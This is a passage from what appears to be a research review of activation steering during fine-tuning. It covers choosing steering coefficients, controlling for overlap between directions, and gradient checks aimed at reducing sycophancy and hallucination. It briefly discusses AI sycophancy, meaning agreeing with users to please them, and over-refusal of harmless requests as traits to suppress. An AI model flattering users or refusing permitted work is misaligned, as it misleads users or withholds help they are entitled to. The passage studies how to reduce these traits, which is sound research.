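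Lee also removed the shared part of two similar directions and got the same trade-off as before. Lee initially took a cosine of 0.785 between the directions as strong evidence of a shared cause, but withdrew the result because randomly shuffled labels produced values between 0.6 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues measured their directions differently, but some of their overlap could also come from general correlations among activations. A matrix of cosines from shuffled labels would help check this.

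### What researchers have tried during fine-tuning

| Remedy | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Longer replies or reasoning before answering | Inference time |
| Gated steering | Inference time |
| Removing overlap between directions | Inference time |
| PCA-guided scaling | Inference time |
| Joint training on resisting pressure and updating | Fine-tuning, without a steering vector |
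| Rewarding useful reasoning steps (SMART) | Fine-tuning, without a steering vector |
| Choosing the coefficient by its side effects | Inference time and preventative steering |
| Checking the gradient | Before preventative steering |

Preventative steering could also use gating, adding the vector only to training examples that show the trait. This should reduce the risk of overshooting, but these experiments didn't test it. Removing the overlap between directions is less certain to work during training, since changes to the weights could bring the overlap back.

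### Choosing the coefficient

Picking the coefficient that reduces the trait most is a poor way to find the best one. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar and colleagues chose the steering strength whose effect on sycophancy differed most from that of random vectors, without considering whether the model still accepted true claims or produced broken text.

A safer method is to first set a limit on how much useful behavior the model may lose, then choose the largest coefficient that stays within it. In Buchan's experiment, a coefficient of 1 reduced agreement with true claims by about 11 points, so a developer willing to lose only five would need a smaller one. A smaller coefficient might still greatly reduce sycophancy, since sycophantic agreement had already fallen below 50% at 0.5.

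For preventative steering, Chen and Arditi reported accuracy on new facts at the coefficient that returned hallucination to its original level, rather than the one that minimized it. Aiming for the original level avoids pushing the trait score past its baseline, but it doesn't prevent every side effect, since the model still lost some of the new facts.

Grant and colleagues used their capitalization test to set the strength of their defenses. They chose a coefficient of 2 because the model still learned about half of the capitalization at that strength. Their goal was to compare steering fairly with inoculation prompting, not to find the best setting. Developers could use the same method with a behavior they care about more, such as agreeing with true claims or helping with harmless requests.

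Searching for a coefficient takes more compute in preventative steering because each value needs its own training run. Tang and colleagues tried 13 values for each combination of model and trait, with one run per value. Small differences between neighboring coefficients could be due to chance, so a developer would need to repeat the most promising runs before choosing between them.

### Checking the gradient before training

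Measuring the gradient along a trait's vector can narrow the choice of steering coefficient and vector before any full training run. If the data still pushes the model toward the trait while the vector is applied, the coefficient may be too small or the vector may be unsuitable.

On Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues found that the measure distinguished a vector that worked from one that didn't. For pirate speech, adding the vector reversed the data's push toward the trait, and steering lowered the final score from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, steering barely helped because the data already pushed slightly away from the trait without it.

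The change in the gradient does not always show how well steering protects against a trait. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the hallucination vector reversed the gradient's push toward hallucination but gave little protection. Steering with a vector for writing in Spanish hardly changed the gradient at the standard coefficient, yet it still kept the model from learning to write in Spanish.

So far, researchers have used the check to predict whether steering will prevent a trait, not whether it will cause over-correction. A developer could also measure the push along directions for refusal or for agreement with true claims. A strong push toward refusal on harmless training data would be a reason to use a smaller coefficient or a different vector. The failures for hallucination and Spanish suggest that the finished model would still need a two-sided test, even if the gradient showed no problem.
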